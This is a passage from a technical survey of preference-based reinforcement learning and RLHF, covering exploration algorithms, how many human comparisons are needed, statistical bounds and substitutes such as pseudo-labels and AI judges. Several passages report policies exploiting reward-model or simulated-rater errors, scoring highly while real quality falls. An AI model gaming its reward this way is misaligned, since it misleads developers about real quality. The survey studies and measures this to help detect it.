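where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and K is their coverability, calculated over whole answers. Coverability compares the candidate policies with the best possible fixed distribution, while the coverage coefficient compares a good policy with the starting model. In the two-answer task, K is at most 2, because a distribution that gives each answer a probability of one half covers every policy. C can still be in the thousands. XPO therefore avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β, although the bound still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

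The proof assumes that the best policy is among the candidates, that α has the right value and that training finds the global minimum of the loss. The last assumption is doubtful because the extra term makes the loss non-convex. Gradient descent may therefore converge to a poor solution.

A preliminary experiment trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with another model as the rater. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat quality. The same training without the extra term scored 27.3 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gain.

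### What the starting model makes affordable

An algorithm that needs few comparisons may still need too much computation. Foster and colleagues count the two costs separately, as the number of answers that receive a reward and the number that the program samples. They study policies of the form

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( θ · φ(x, y) / β )

where φ is a list of d features of the prompt and answer, and training changes only the weights θ. This corresponds roughly to training only the last layer of a language model.

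They prove that poor coverage makes learning expensive for any algorithm of this kind. In the worst case, it must either request rewards for at least one eighth as many answers as there are possible answers, or sample a number of answers at least proportional to the smallest of

C, exp(1 / (2β)) and exp(β²d / 2)

With a weak penalty and many features, the last two numbers are very large, so C sets the limit. The proof uses a problem with a single high-reward answer that the starting model rarely gives. The algorithm can look for this answer by trying different weights θ until one makes it likely, but the number of attempts grows exponentially with d. It can also find the answer by drawing about C samples from the starting model.

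Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, accepts this sampling cost but asks for few rewards:

- For each prompt, it samples many pairs of answers from the starting model and calculates the difference z between the features of the two answers. It requests rewards for a pair only if √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z) is above a threshold, where Σ is λI plus the sum of z zᵀ over the pairs already selected. Dueling Posterior Sampling measures its uncertainty about a difference in reward in the same way.
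- It fits a linear reward model to all the rewards so far.
- It builds a new policy from this reward model, but treats the predicted difference between two answers as zero if it is still too uncertain.
- It samples from the new policy by *rejection sampling*, which means drawing answers from the starting model and being more likely to keep those with a higher predicted reward. It requests rewards for the answer it keeps and for an ordinary one, then fits the reward model again.

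For example, suppose there are two features, λ = 1 and the threshold is 0.8. A first pair with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 1, so the program requests rewards. A second pair with the same z has an uncertainty of 0.71, so the program skips it. A pair with z = (0, 1) still has an uncertainty of 1, so the program requests rewards for it. The program can examine thousands of rewordings of the same two answers without asking anyone about them.

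The number of rewards needed depends on d, β and the permitted error, but not on C. The number of samples is proportional to C times the square of the number of rewards, with some smaller factors. The finished policy also takes a lot of computation to use, because each answer requires about C samples from the starting model. Foster and colleagues argue that some extra sampling is unavoidable. They prove that methods like XPO, which change only the training loss and produce an ordinary policy of the form above, can't guarantee both few rewards and a manageable running time. The results are for numerical rewards, but they say their main algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

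Exploring token by token can be much more efficient. If an answer has ten tokens and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, but no single token can become more than 2.5 times as likely. Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that explores at each token can replace C with a token-level coefficient, if the best policy can be written as a model that generates one token at a time.

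### Choosing answers by uncertainty

A simpler approach is to sample several answers in the ordinary way and use uncertainty only to decide which two to compare. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* with Gemini Nano, a small language model. For each prompt, Nano wrote 100 answers, the program chose two, and a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro compared them. Nano didn't change during the experiment. The comparisons trained only a separate, small reward model, which took Nano's internal representation of each answer as input.

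They tried four ways of choosing a pair:

- *Passive exploration* takes two different answers at random.
- *Boltzmann exploration* favours answers with a high predicted reward.
- *Infomax* takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most across an ensemble of ten reward models.
- *Double Thompson sampling* picks one of the ten at random and takes the answer it scores highest. It then picks again until it gets a different answer.

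To measure performance, the program used the learned reward model to select the best of 100 new answers, and the simulated rater compared that answer with an ordinary one. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the performance that passive exploration reached after 30,000 comparisons with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used comparisons to reduce uncertainty about answers that were already clearly poor. Double Thompson sampling selects only answers that at least one plausible reward model scores highest.

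In the 2026 study by Asghari and colleagues, the language model also learned. Their most efficient version sampled 16 answers from the current policy and chose the pair whose predicted preference varied most across 100 small networks attached to the reward model. For a prompt asking about the sentiment of a comment, that pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which any rater would find hard to rank.

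This version matched offline training on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Part of the reduction comes from fresh data, since online training with random pairs also did much better than offline training. The selection rule is essentially infomax, which did poorly in the earlier study. It may work better here because all 16 answers come from an improving policy, so fewer comparisons include bad answers. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work reported data-efficiency gains of only 2 to 5 times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

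They also project, by extrapolation, that 1 million comparisons would match 1 billion offline ones. They fitted a simple curve to each method's results and extended the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of comparisons they had tested.

### The case for ordinary sampling

Some researchers argue that repeatedly collecting comparisons of ordinary samples is enough. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty keeps the best policy's probability for every answer between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its original value. A policy fitted to the current estimates therefore still gives some probability to every answer that the starting model gives.

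Their algorithm compares one answer from the current policy with one from the starting model, refits, and repeats. This is close to XPO without the extra term. They prove that the total loss during learning grows at most in proportion to

exp(1/β) · log T

where T is the number of comparisons, leaving out the complexity of the candidate models. The logarithm is very favourable. Going from 1,000 to 1 million comparisons only doubles log T, while √T, the usual rate without a penalty, increases about 32 times. In their simulations, the simple method also did about as well as more elaborate ones.

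But exp(1/β) is 2.7 for β = 1, about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ for β = 0.01, so the result is compatible with Xie and colleagues' example. Ordinary sampling works well when the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, but it can fail when the best policy is far from that model.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with *active preference learning* (APL) in four language models trained with online DPO. APL first selects the prompts with the most varied answers, then the answer pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The two methods had similar win rates, but APL took about 20 times as long per round.

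APL did help in one case, when Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless. Some of the runs with random pairs collapsed. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points with random pairs, depending on the judge, but barely changed with APL. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

| | Dwaracherla and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
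| Language model | Gemini Nano, not updated | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | four models, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Separate reward model | yes | yes | no |
| How the program chose pairs | plausible best answers | disagreement about the preference | varied prompts, then large reward differences |
| Rater | simulated | simulated | reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Result | about 10 times fewer comparisons than random pairs | over 10 times fewer than offline training | no consistent gain over random pairs |

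The studies tested different rules, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A large difference in implicit reward means the model is already confident which answer is better, so the comparison is informative mainly when the model is wrong. Disagreement among reward models instead identifies preferences the data haven't settled. Asghari and colleagues also found that methods without a separate reward model weren't competitive in their tests. A fairer test would use an ensemble of reward models to choose pairs from the same candidates in Oh and colleagues' set-up.

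None of the three studies used human raters during training, and the two that report large savings measured success with the same simulated rater that supplied the labels. A policy that learned to exploit that rater's mistakes would appear to improve. For example, when Oh and colleagues used a weak judge, some of their policies won more than 90% of comparisons against the starting model while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

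## How many comparisons are needed

Better exploration can reduce the number of comparisons needed, but a developer still has to decide how many to pay for. Published totals range from several hundred to more than a million. These totals are hard to compare because developers count different things and a single comparison can take a few seconds or several minutes.

### Reported counts

The first three rows of the table come from Christiano and colleagues, who taught one behaviour at a time. The next comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts. The rows for 2022 describe InstructGPT and the assistant that Anthropic presented in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The last two describe Meta's Llama 2 and NVIDIA's open dataset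 HelpSteer3-Preference. The developers have long since replaced the models in the rows up to 2023.

| Year | What people compared | Reported count | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | clips of simulated robots | 700 pairs per task | mostly contractors |
| 2017 | clips of Atari games | 5,500 pairs per game | contractors |
| 2017 | clips of new behaviours, such as the backflip | 800 to 1,300 pairs each | the researchers |
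| 2020 | summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 pairs | contractors |
| 2022 | InstructGPT's answers | 33,207 prompts with 4 to 9 ranked answers each | about 40 contractors |
| 2022 | replies from Anthropic's assistant | about 162,000 pairs | crowdworkers |
| 2023 | replies from Llama 2 | over 1 million pairs | paid annotators |
| 2025 | answers in HelpSteer3-Preference | over 40,000 pairs | human annotators |

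Reported counts can differ even for the same dataset. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives 92,000 pairs for the Reddit summaries, perhaps because that figure includes comparisons that Stiennon's group left out of its total.

The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of effort. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing for the same run cost about $25. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues took "thousands of labeler hours". Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, because the judge had to read a post and two summaries.

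### Prompts, rankings and pairs

InstructGPT's comparison count is the hardest to interpret. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs, and all 33,207 prompts gave between 199,000 and 1.2 million. Ouyang and colleagues say only that there were an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts.

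The 36 pairs aren't independent. Each answer appears in eight of them, so if the contractor misreads one answer, up to eight labels can be wrong. Many labels are also redundant, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, about as many outcomes as 18 yes-or-no questions can have, so the ranking can't contain more information than about 18 independent comparisons.

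When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs of answers into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer was used in up to eight separate updates. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update stopped the overfitting. It also saved computation, since the network had to process each answer only once.

A typical conversation in Anthropic's data contains about four comparisons, so its 162,000 pairs come from roughly 40,000 conversations. Pairs from the same conversation also overlap, because they share most of their text.

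### Is this "massive data"?

The InstructGPT paper, which Ji and colleagues cite for the possible need for "massive data", describes three datasets:

| Stage | Training prompts | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12,725 | write an answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | rank 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | none |

Ouyang and colleagues say the cost of aligning a model is "modest relative to pretraining", meaning the initial training of GPT-3 on ordinary text. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation. The imitation stage took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% as much. They say the cost of collecting the data and running all the experiments was also a fraction of the cost of GPT-3, but they give no figure for the labelling alone. This training helped customers more than making the model 100 times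 larger did.

So the citation gives the claim some support if "massive" refers to human labour, but not if it means large by the standards of machine learning. If each ranking took five minutes, 33,207 of them would take nearly 2,800 hours, excluding the time spent writing answers for the imitation stage. Because of the cost, the researchers had only one contractor label most of the comparisons.

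The survey isn't consistent on this point. Elsewhere, Ji and colleagues say that learning from comparisons may need a substantial amount of data, but that some studies suggest a smaller amount, citing the work on robots and Atari games. Both can be true, because a backflip is a far narrower task than answering any question a customer might type.

### What sets the number

The breadth of the task matters because comparisons about one kind of behaviour may do little to help a reward model judge another. About 3.5% of InstructGPT's 33,207 reward-model prompts, or around 1,200, asked for classification. A developer who needs a reliable reward model for each kind of request has to look at the count for each kind rather than the total.

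Disagreement between people matters too. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. Suppose two people are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

so 73% agreement means that each is right about 84% of the time. A majority of five such people would be right at least 95% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. By the same reasoning each would be right about 75% of the time, and it would take nine of them to reach 95%.

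This calculation treats every disagreement as an error and every pair as equally hard. Many disagreements are differences in taste, and in those cases a majority vote hides the minority's view instead of correcting a mistake. Anthropic chose not to filter its crowdworkers by agreement, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking.

The other two influences are the size of the reward difference and the accuracy the developer wants. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can calculate their effect exactly.

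### Measuring one gap

Suppose answer A has a score that is Δ higher than answer B's, and people compare the two n times. Each time they choose A with probability p = σ(Δ). The share of people who choose A estimates p, with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The developer wants the error in Δ, not in p. The slope of the logistic function at Δ is p(1 − p), so a small error in p becomes an error in Δ that is 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as large. Multiplying the two gives

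standard error of Δ = 1 / √( n · p(1 − p) )

To get a standard error of 0.1, the developer therefore needs

n = 100 / ( p(1 − p) ) = 100 · ( exp(Δ) + 2 + exp(−Δ) )

A true gap of 1 gives a p of 0.731 and an n of about 510, while a gap of 5 gives a p of 0.993 and an n of about 15,000. The table also lists how many independent judgements are needed for a majority vote to pick the better answer at least 95% of the time.

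| True gap | Chance of choosing the better answer | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Judgements for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 | about 1,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 | 11 |
| 3 | 95% | 2,200 | 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 | 1 |

When one answer is much better than another, a few comparisons show which is better, but measuring the size of the gap takes many more. If people almost always choose A, their choices fit a gap of 5 about as well as a gap of 6, and only the rare choices of B can distinguish the two. With a gap of 5, people choose B about once in 150 comparisons, so it takes 15,000 comparisons to collect about 100 such choices. With a gap of 1, 510 comparisons contain about 137.

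Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of that error. Estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 2,000 comparisons.

A developer can use fewer comparisons by adding a third answer halfway between the two. Each half of the gap is then 2.5, and people choose the better answer 92% of the time. Each half takes about 2,850 comparisons, or 5,700 in total, to give the same standard error of 0.1 on the whole gap. Training a reward model on many answers of varied quality has a similar benefit, because a large gap never has to be measured from one lopsided pair.

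The size of a large gap in reward often doesn't matter, because the policy will choose the higher-scoring option either way. It does matter when training weighs the reward against something else. For instance, if training penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, an error in the score changes how far the policy moves. Size also matters when the agent has to decide whether to take a gamble.

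### Bounds that grow with the reward range

The exponential in this formula also appears in theory. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that all earlier guarantees for a family of online algorithms that includes XPO grow exponentially with R_max, the largest possible reward.

Such a guarantee soon becomes useless for language models, where one answer is often so clearly better than another that nearly everyone would choose it. If 99.99% of people would, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward gap of 9.2, and exp(9.2) is about 10,000. The bound therefore requires more comparisons as the gap widens, even though wider gaps are easier for people to judge.

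Xie and colleagues, who proposed XPO, had suspected that the exponential growth might be unavoidable. The 2025 paper proves that it can be avoided, using an algorithm called SE-POPO, which it presents as the first to do so. It also argues that the growth was a real weakness of the earlier algorithms and not just a result of loose proofs. The halfway answer in the worked case helps explain why improvement is possible, since measuring a large gap takes many comparisons only if the algorithm relies on lopsided pairs.

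### A guarantee for a finite number of comparisons

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove a guarantee for general PbRL that holds after a finite number of comparisons. They believe it is the first of its kind, since the guarantee for Dueling Posterior Sampling holds only in the long run. They count comparisons separately from steps of experience.

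Perfectly consistent judges, who always pick the run with the higher reward, can prefer a policy that is worse on average. Suppose one policy earns 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average, but these judges will prefer it only 10% of the time. With three policies, such preferences can even form a cycle, so that no policy is best. If the choices instead followed the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards as the scores, the first policy would win 52% of the time.

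Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the policy with the higher expected return always wins more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in return. Their algorithm then works backwards from the end of the episode:

- At each state that can occur on the last step, people compare runs that take different actions there, and the program keeps the action that wins.
- At each state one step earlier, it tests every action in the same way, with the rest of the run following the choices it has already made.
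- It continues until it reaches the first step.
- If the agent can't start from any state it likes, the program gives it an artificial reward for reaching the state it wants to test next.

With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the best return, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most proportional to

H² · S · A · log(S/δ) / ε²

In general, any algorithm needs at least about S · A / ε² comparisons, so the bound is within a factor of roughly H² of the best possible. The bound has no exponential term because the comparisons only have to show which action wins, and the assumption makes larger differences easier to detect. This form of the bound also requires that a policy beat a much worse one at least as reliably as it beats a slightly worse one. A second version of the algorithm uses less experience but up to S/H times as many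 comparisons, which is usually a bad trade if people do the judging.

One of the tests used a grid of 4 by 4 squares, which the agent crosses in six moves by going right or down. With ε = 0.1, the bound comes to about 115,000 without its logarithm and constants. The agent had at most 120 episodes, enough for 60 comparisons, yet it almost always found the best policy when the simulated judge made hardly any errors. With a noisier judge, the results varied widely. Because the bound has to cover the hardest task of that size, it is a better guide to how the need for data grows than to how much data a given task needs.

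### Where the assumptions fail

Xu and colleagues' guarantee depends on visiting every state that matters, which is possible on a grid but not in a conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. A neural network can generalise from similar texts, so not every text has to be tested, but the number of comparisons then depends on how well the network generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

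Mistakes on easy pairs also distort the Bradley–Terry calculation. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. With a 5% error rate, people would choose the better answer in a pair with a gap of 5 about 94.4% of the time instead of 99.3%. A calculation that ignored the mistakes would estimate the gap as 2.8. Collecting 15,000 comparisons would reduce the uncertainty around that estimate without correcting it. Christiano and colleagues' model guards against this bias by including an error rate.

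In simulations at these rates, such mistakes had a minor effect on most Atari games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Christiano and colleagues also compared human labels with labels from a program that made no mistakes. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task where they were better because people had been asked to favour a robot that stood upright. On most of the games, human labels did about as well as 40% fewer labels from the program.

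The standard formulas also treat comparisons as independent, but comparisons from the same ranking, conversation or few people are not. Early in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Collecting more comparisons from the same workers doesn't average out the habits they share.

### How reward models improve with data

Measured learning curves are a better guide than these bounds. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

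At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons gains 3.3 points, and gaining another 3.3 would take a total of 512,000. Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2022. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each additional point took more comparisons than the last.

More labels don't guarantee a better policy, however. The Atari study from 2018 compared agents trained with 3,400 and 6,800 labels on six games. With twice the labels, the score was higher on three games, the same on one and lower on two:

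| Game | 3,400 labels | 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 |

Accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how a reward model will perform once a policy starts to exploit it. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies more and more strongly against an early reward model. People liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the model's scores and people's preferences moved in opposite directions.

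In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this effect depends on the amount of data. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, which made labels inexpensive and let them check the true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data led to better policies and made exploitation less harmful. The threshold comes from one set of models and simulated labels, so it is only a rough guide for other setups.

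The 2025 paper *WorldPM* used a much larger dataset. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums. The models kept getting better at detecting deceptively flawed answers as the data grew. On questions with objectively correct answers, only the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, neither more data nor larger models clearly helped. Forum preferences differ from paid comparisons, but the results suggest that a single learning curve can hide very different trends, and that more data won't settle questions on which people's tastes differ.

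The gains should also shrink as the policy improves, because more of the comparisons will be between two good answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward models are less accurate on pairs in which both answers score highly. Good answers are harder to tell apart because the gaps between them are smaller, and the early data contain few of them. Anthropic responded by collecting 22,000 comparisons of answers from its latest models, which it updated about once a week for five weeks.

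### Setting a budget

Neither the theory nor other people's totals reliably show how many comparisons are needed, so a developer has to estimate the number from the task itself. A good first step is a pilot in which at least two people independently judge each of a few hundred pairs, drawn from the full range of prompts or situations. With 300 pairs, an agreement rate of 73% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The developer should also record ties, skipped pairs and the time per judgement, and look at agreement separately for each kind of task. Very low agreement may mean the instructions are unclear, which is cheaper to fix before buying thousands of labels.

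The agreement rate also limits how accurate the reward model can look. If two interchangeable people agree with probability g, the best possible accuracy at predicting one person's choice lies between

g and ( 1 + √(2g − 1) ) / 2

If two people agree on 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can reach in predicting one person's choices is between 73% and 84%. The limit is 84% if all pairs are equally hard, and 73% if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model with 75% accuracy may therefore be close to the limit, and can agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other.

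The developer next plots a learning curve by collecting a first batch of, for example, 8,000 comparisons and training the reward model on random subsets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Plotting accuracy against the logarithm of the number of training comparisons shows the gain per doubling. The test comparisons have to come from different prompts than the training data, and preferably from different users, because near-copies of the training pairs would inflate the measured accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user partly for this reason.

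The test set also has to be large enough. With 2,000 independent test pairs and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, as large as the typical gain from doubling the training data. Fitting a line to the results of several doublings is therefore safer than relying on the last two results.

The curve can be used to estimate the cost of further gains. If a comparison costs $1 and each doubling adds 1.1 points, going from 8,000 to 16,000 comparisons costs $8,000, while going from 64,000 to 128,000 costs $64,000 for the same gain. A flat curve well below the agreement limit suggests that more of the same data won't help, but a larger reward model, clearer instructions or comparisons of different behaviour might.

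The decision to stop collecting comparisons should depend on how good a policy the reward model produces, as well as on the reward model's accuracy. The developer can train one policy with half the comparisons and another with all of them, then ask people which policy's responses they prefer. With 400 judgements, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is about the smallest win rate that can be distinguished from chance. Anthropic used another check, which needs no new labels. It trained separate reward models on two halves of its data, trained a policy against one and scored the policy with the other. If the score from the first reward model keeps rising while the score from the second levels off or falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the first.

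Before collecting the main batch, the developer should write down a stopping rule that combines these measurements. For example, collection could stop when doubling the data again would add less than 1 point of accuracy and people no longer prefer the policy trained on all the data to the one trained on half. If accuracy has levelled off but the two halves of the data give different results for the latest policy, the remaining money is better spent on comparisons of that policy's behaviour.

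## Getting by with fewer human labels

When a developer can't collect enough human comparisons, the main substitutes are the reward model's own predictions, data from other tasks, behaviour known to be bad, another model's judgement, and tests that make comparisons unnecessary.

### Labels from the reward model itself

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trains the reward model on human comparisons and some of a robot's unlabelled behaviour. The method works on top of PEBBLE.

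The program draws unjudged pairs from the stored experience, ten times as many as people have judged. If the reward model gives one clip a probability above a threshold τ, the program labels that clip as the preferred one. This is a *pseudo-label*. The total loss is

loss = usual loss on human labels + λ · usual loss on pseudo-labels

Park and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. A pseudo-label contains no new information about the person, so it can help only by extending the person's earlier distinctions to similar behaviour.

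SURF also crops the clips. Given a pair of 50-step clips, it might keep steps 2 to 46 of one and steps 5 to 49 of the other, and reuse the original label. The cropped clips must have the same length because the reward model adds up scores over the steps. The label can become wrong if the crop removes the moment that decided the preference, such as a landing on the last step.

With 400 comparisons on a window-opening task, SURF did as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE did much worse. In its original tests, PEBBLE matched such an agent with 2,500 comparisons, although fewer might have been enough. On a walking task, adding either pseudo-labels or cropping to PEBBLE improved its performance, and adding both worked best.

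The saving may not be general. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) later ran PEBBLE, SURF and two similar methods on nine simulated tasks and found that PEBBLE did about as well as the others. The SURF tests also used a simulated judge that never made mistakes. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) describe a benchmark in which PEBBLE did much worse once the simulated judge made errors. Pseudo-labels could add to that harm, because a reward model trained on wrong labels produces more wrong labels.

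### How a wrong pseudo-label reinforces itself

Suppose a person would prefer the delivery robot to use the courtyard but has seen only corridor runs. The reward model's untested score for a courtyard run happens to be 4.6 lower than its score for a corridor run. The model therefore gives the corridor run a 99% chance of being preferred, which is just high enough for a pseudo-label.

The arithmetic is simple if training adjusts the gap between the two scores directly, with a step size of 1. Each update on the pseudo-label then widens the gap by the probability the model gives the other answer, which starts at 0.01. After 1,000 updates the gap is 7.0 and the model's confidence is 99.9%, although nobody has judged a courtyard run.

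A human answer would correct this quickly, since each update on it would narrow the gap by almost 1. But a program that chooses pairs by how much the reward models disagree is unlikely to choose one on which they all agree.

A high confidence threshold stops these pseudo-labels from cancelling out human corrections. Suppose training uses four pseudo-labels for every human label. If the model's confidence in the corridor is p, the pseudo-labels widen the gap by 4(1 − p) and the human label narrows it by p. Without a threshold, the two cancel at p = 0.8, so the model stays 80% sure of the wrong answer however often the person corrects it. With a threshold of 0.99, the pseudo-labels drop out once confidence falls below 99%, leaving only the human labels. In the SURF tests, a threshold of 0.95 did worse than the higher thresholds tested.

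### Other tasks, bad behaviour and demonstrations

Comparisons from one task can help with another. A robot has to reach for a handle to open a drawer, for example, and also to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, use earlier tasks to find good starting weights for a new reward model. With ψ for the weights, D_i for the comparisons from task i, L for the usual loss and α for the step size, pre-training minimises

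Σ L( ψ − α ∇L(ψ, D_i), D_i )

The first term inside the brackets is the weights after one step of training on task i. Pre-training therefore favours weights that adapt quickly to each task, even if they don't suit any task before that step. On the new task, the program restarts from these weights after every round of answers and adapts them to all the answers so far.

After pre-training on ten tasks, agents succeeded almost every time on nearly all of six new robot-arm tasks, using a twentieth as many comparisons as PEBBLE's original tests. A program generated the comparisons for both the new tasks and the earlier ones, using known rewards for the earlier ones. The method therefore saves labels only if somebody has already written rewards or collected preferences for similar tasks.

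Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method on a real robot arm, after training in simulation. When the arm pushed a block towards each of two targets, the block ended up 19 cm and 6 cm away on average, compared with 28 cm and 17 cm for PEBBLE. In simulated tests with people, PEBBLE failed to learn to close a window but made some progress on closing a door. The robot can close the door by slamming its arm into it, while the pre-trained reward model gave higher rewards for grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

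Examples of bad behaviour are easier to obtain than examples of good behaviour. Muslimani and Taylor let a random policy act for 50,000 steps and gave every step the lowest possible reward. They trained the reward model on this data before people compared any clips, so it already gave random behaviour low scores. They also trained the agent briefly on the same data so that the first clips people saw would show something other than random behaviour.

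They added this pre-training to four methods on nine tasks. It significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations and never made either significantly worse. It also beat plain PEBBLE on two simple tasks in a study with 16 people, who gave 40 or 48 answers per agent. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed tested their methods on people other than the researchers.

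Giving all the random data the lowest reward mislabels any good steps in it. If Hopper accidentally leaves the ground while flailing, the step the person wants most gets the lowest reward. This matters little if nearly all the behaviour is bad. Data from partly trained agents on related tasks worked about as well as the random data, but those agents scored only 15% to 20% as much as fully trained ones.

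An expert demonstration can also help more than extra comparisons. Gao and colleagues report that SPW averaged 62% success with one demonstration and 100 comparisons, while the standard reward model averaged 42% with 200 comparisons and no demonstration.

### Another model as the judge

For language models, the usual substitute for a human labeler is another language model. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a model reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better one. The rest of the training loop stays the same.

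*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the main early comparison of AI and human labels, reports that the two gave about the same performance in summarisation and in helpful and harmless dialogue. Training also improved on the starting model when that same model supplied the labels. Results were better when the judging model scored each answer directly during training than when a separate reward model was fitted to its labels. Direct scoring also leaves no fitted reward model to go out of date, but the judge has to process every answer the policy produces.

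AI feedback is also possible in control tasks. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes methods in which a vision-language model compares images of an agent's behaviour.

How well an AI judge agrees with people depends on the task and the model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested several judges on real human preferences between answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 68% and 67%. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on data that people had helped to select, scored 77%. On a different test that measured correctness, the reasoning model o3-mini chose the right answer in every coding pair but in only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs.

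Collecting more AI labels doesn't remove the judge's bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the AI's chance of preferring an answer as a proxy for a person's chance of preferring it. Suppose people choose answer A 73% of the time and the AI chooses it 80% of the time. These percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.99 and 1.39, so even a million AI labels would leave an error of about 0.39. Estimating the gap from about 33 human comparisons would give a standard error of the same size.

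The review also mentions 2026 work on combining many AI labels with a few human ones. This should save the most human labels if the bias in the AI labels has a simple pattern, such as a preference for long answers. The developer can then measure the bias on a small sample labeled by humans and correct all the AI labels at once.

### Curating 40 million comparisons

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of reward models trained on preference pairs that people and models selected together. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million after two stages of selection.

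In the first stage, people and language models built a set of about 1 million pairs over eight rounds. People supplied the most trusted labels. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Several language models labelled other pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each human-labelled pair the reward model got wrong, a program fetched up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label next.

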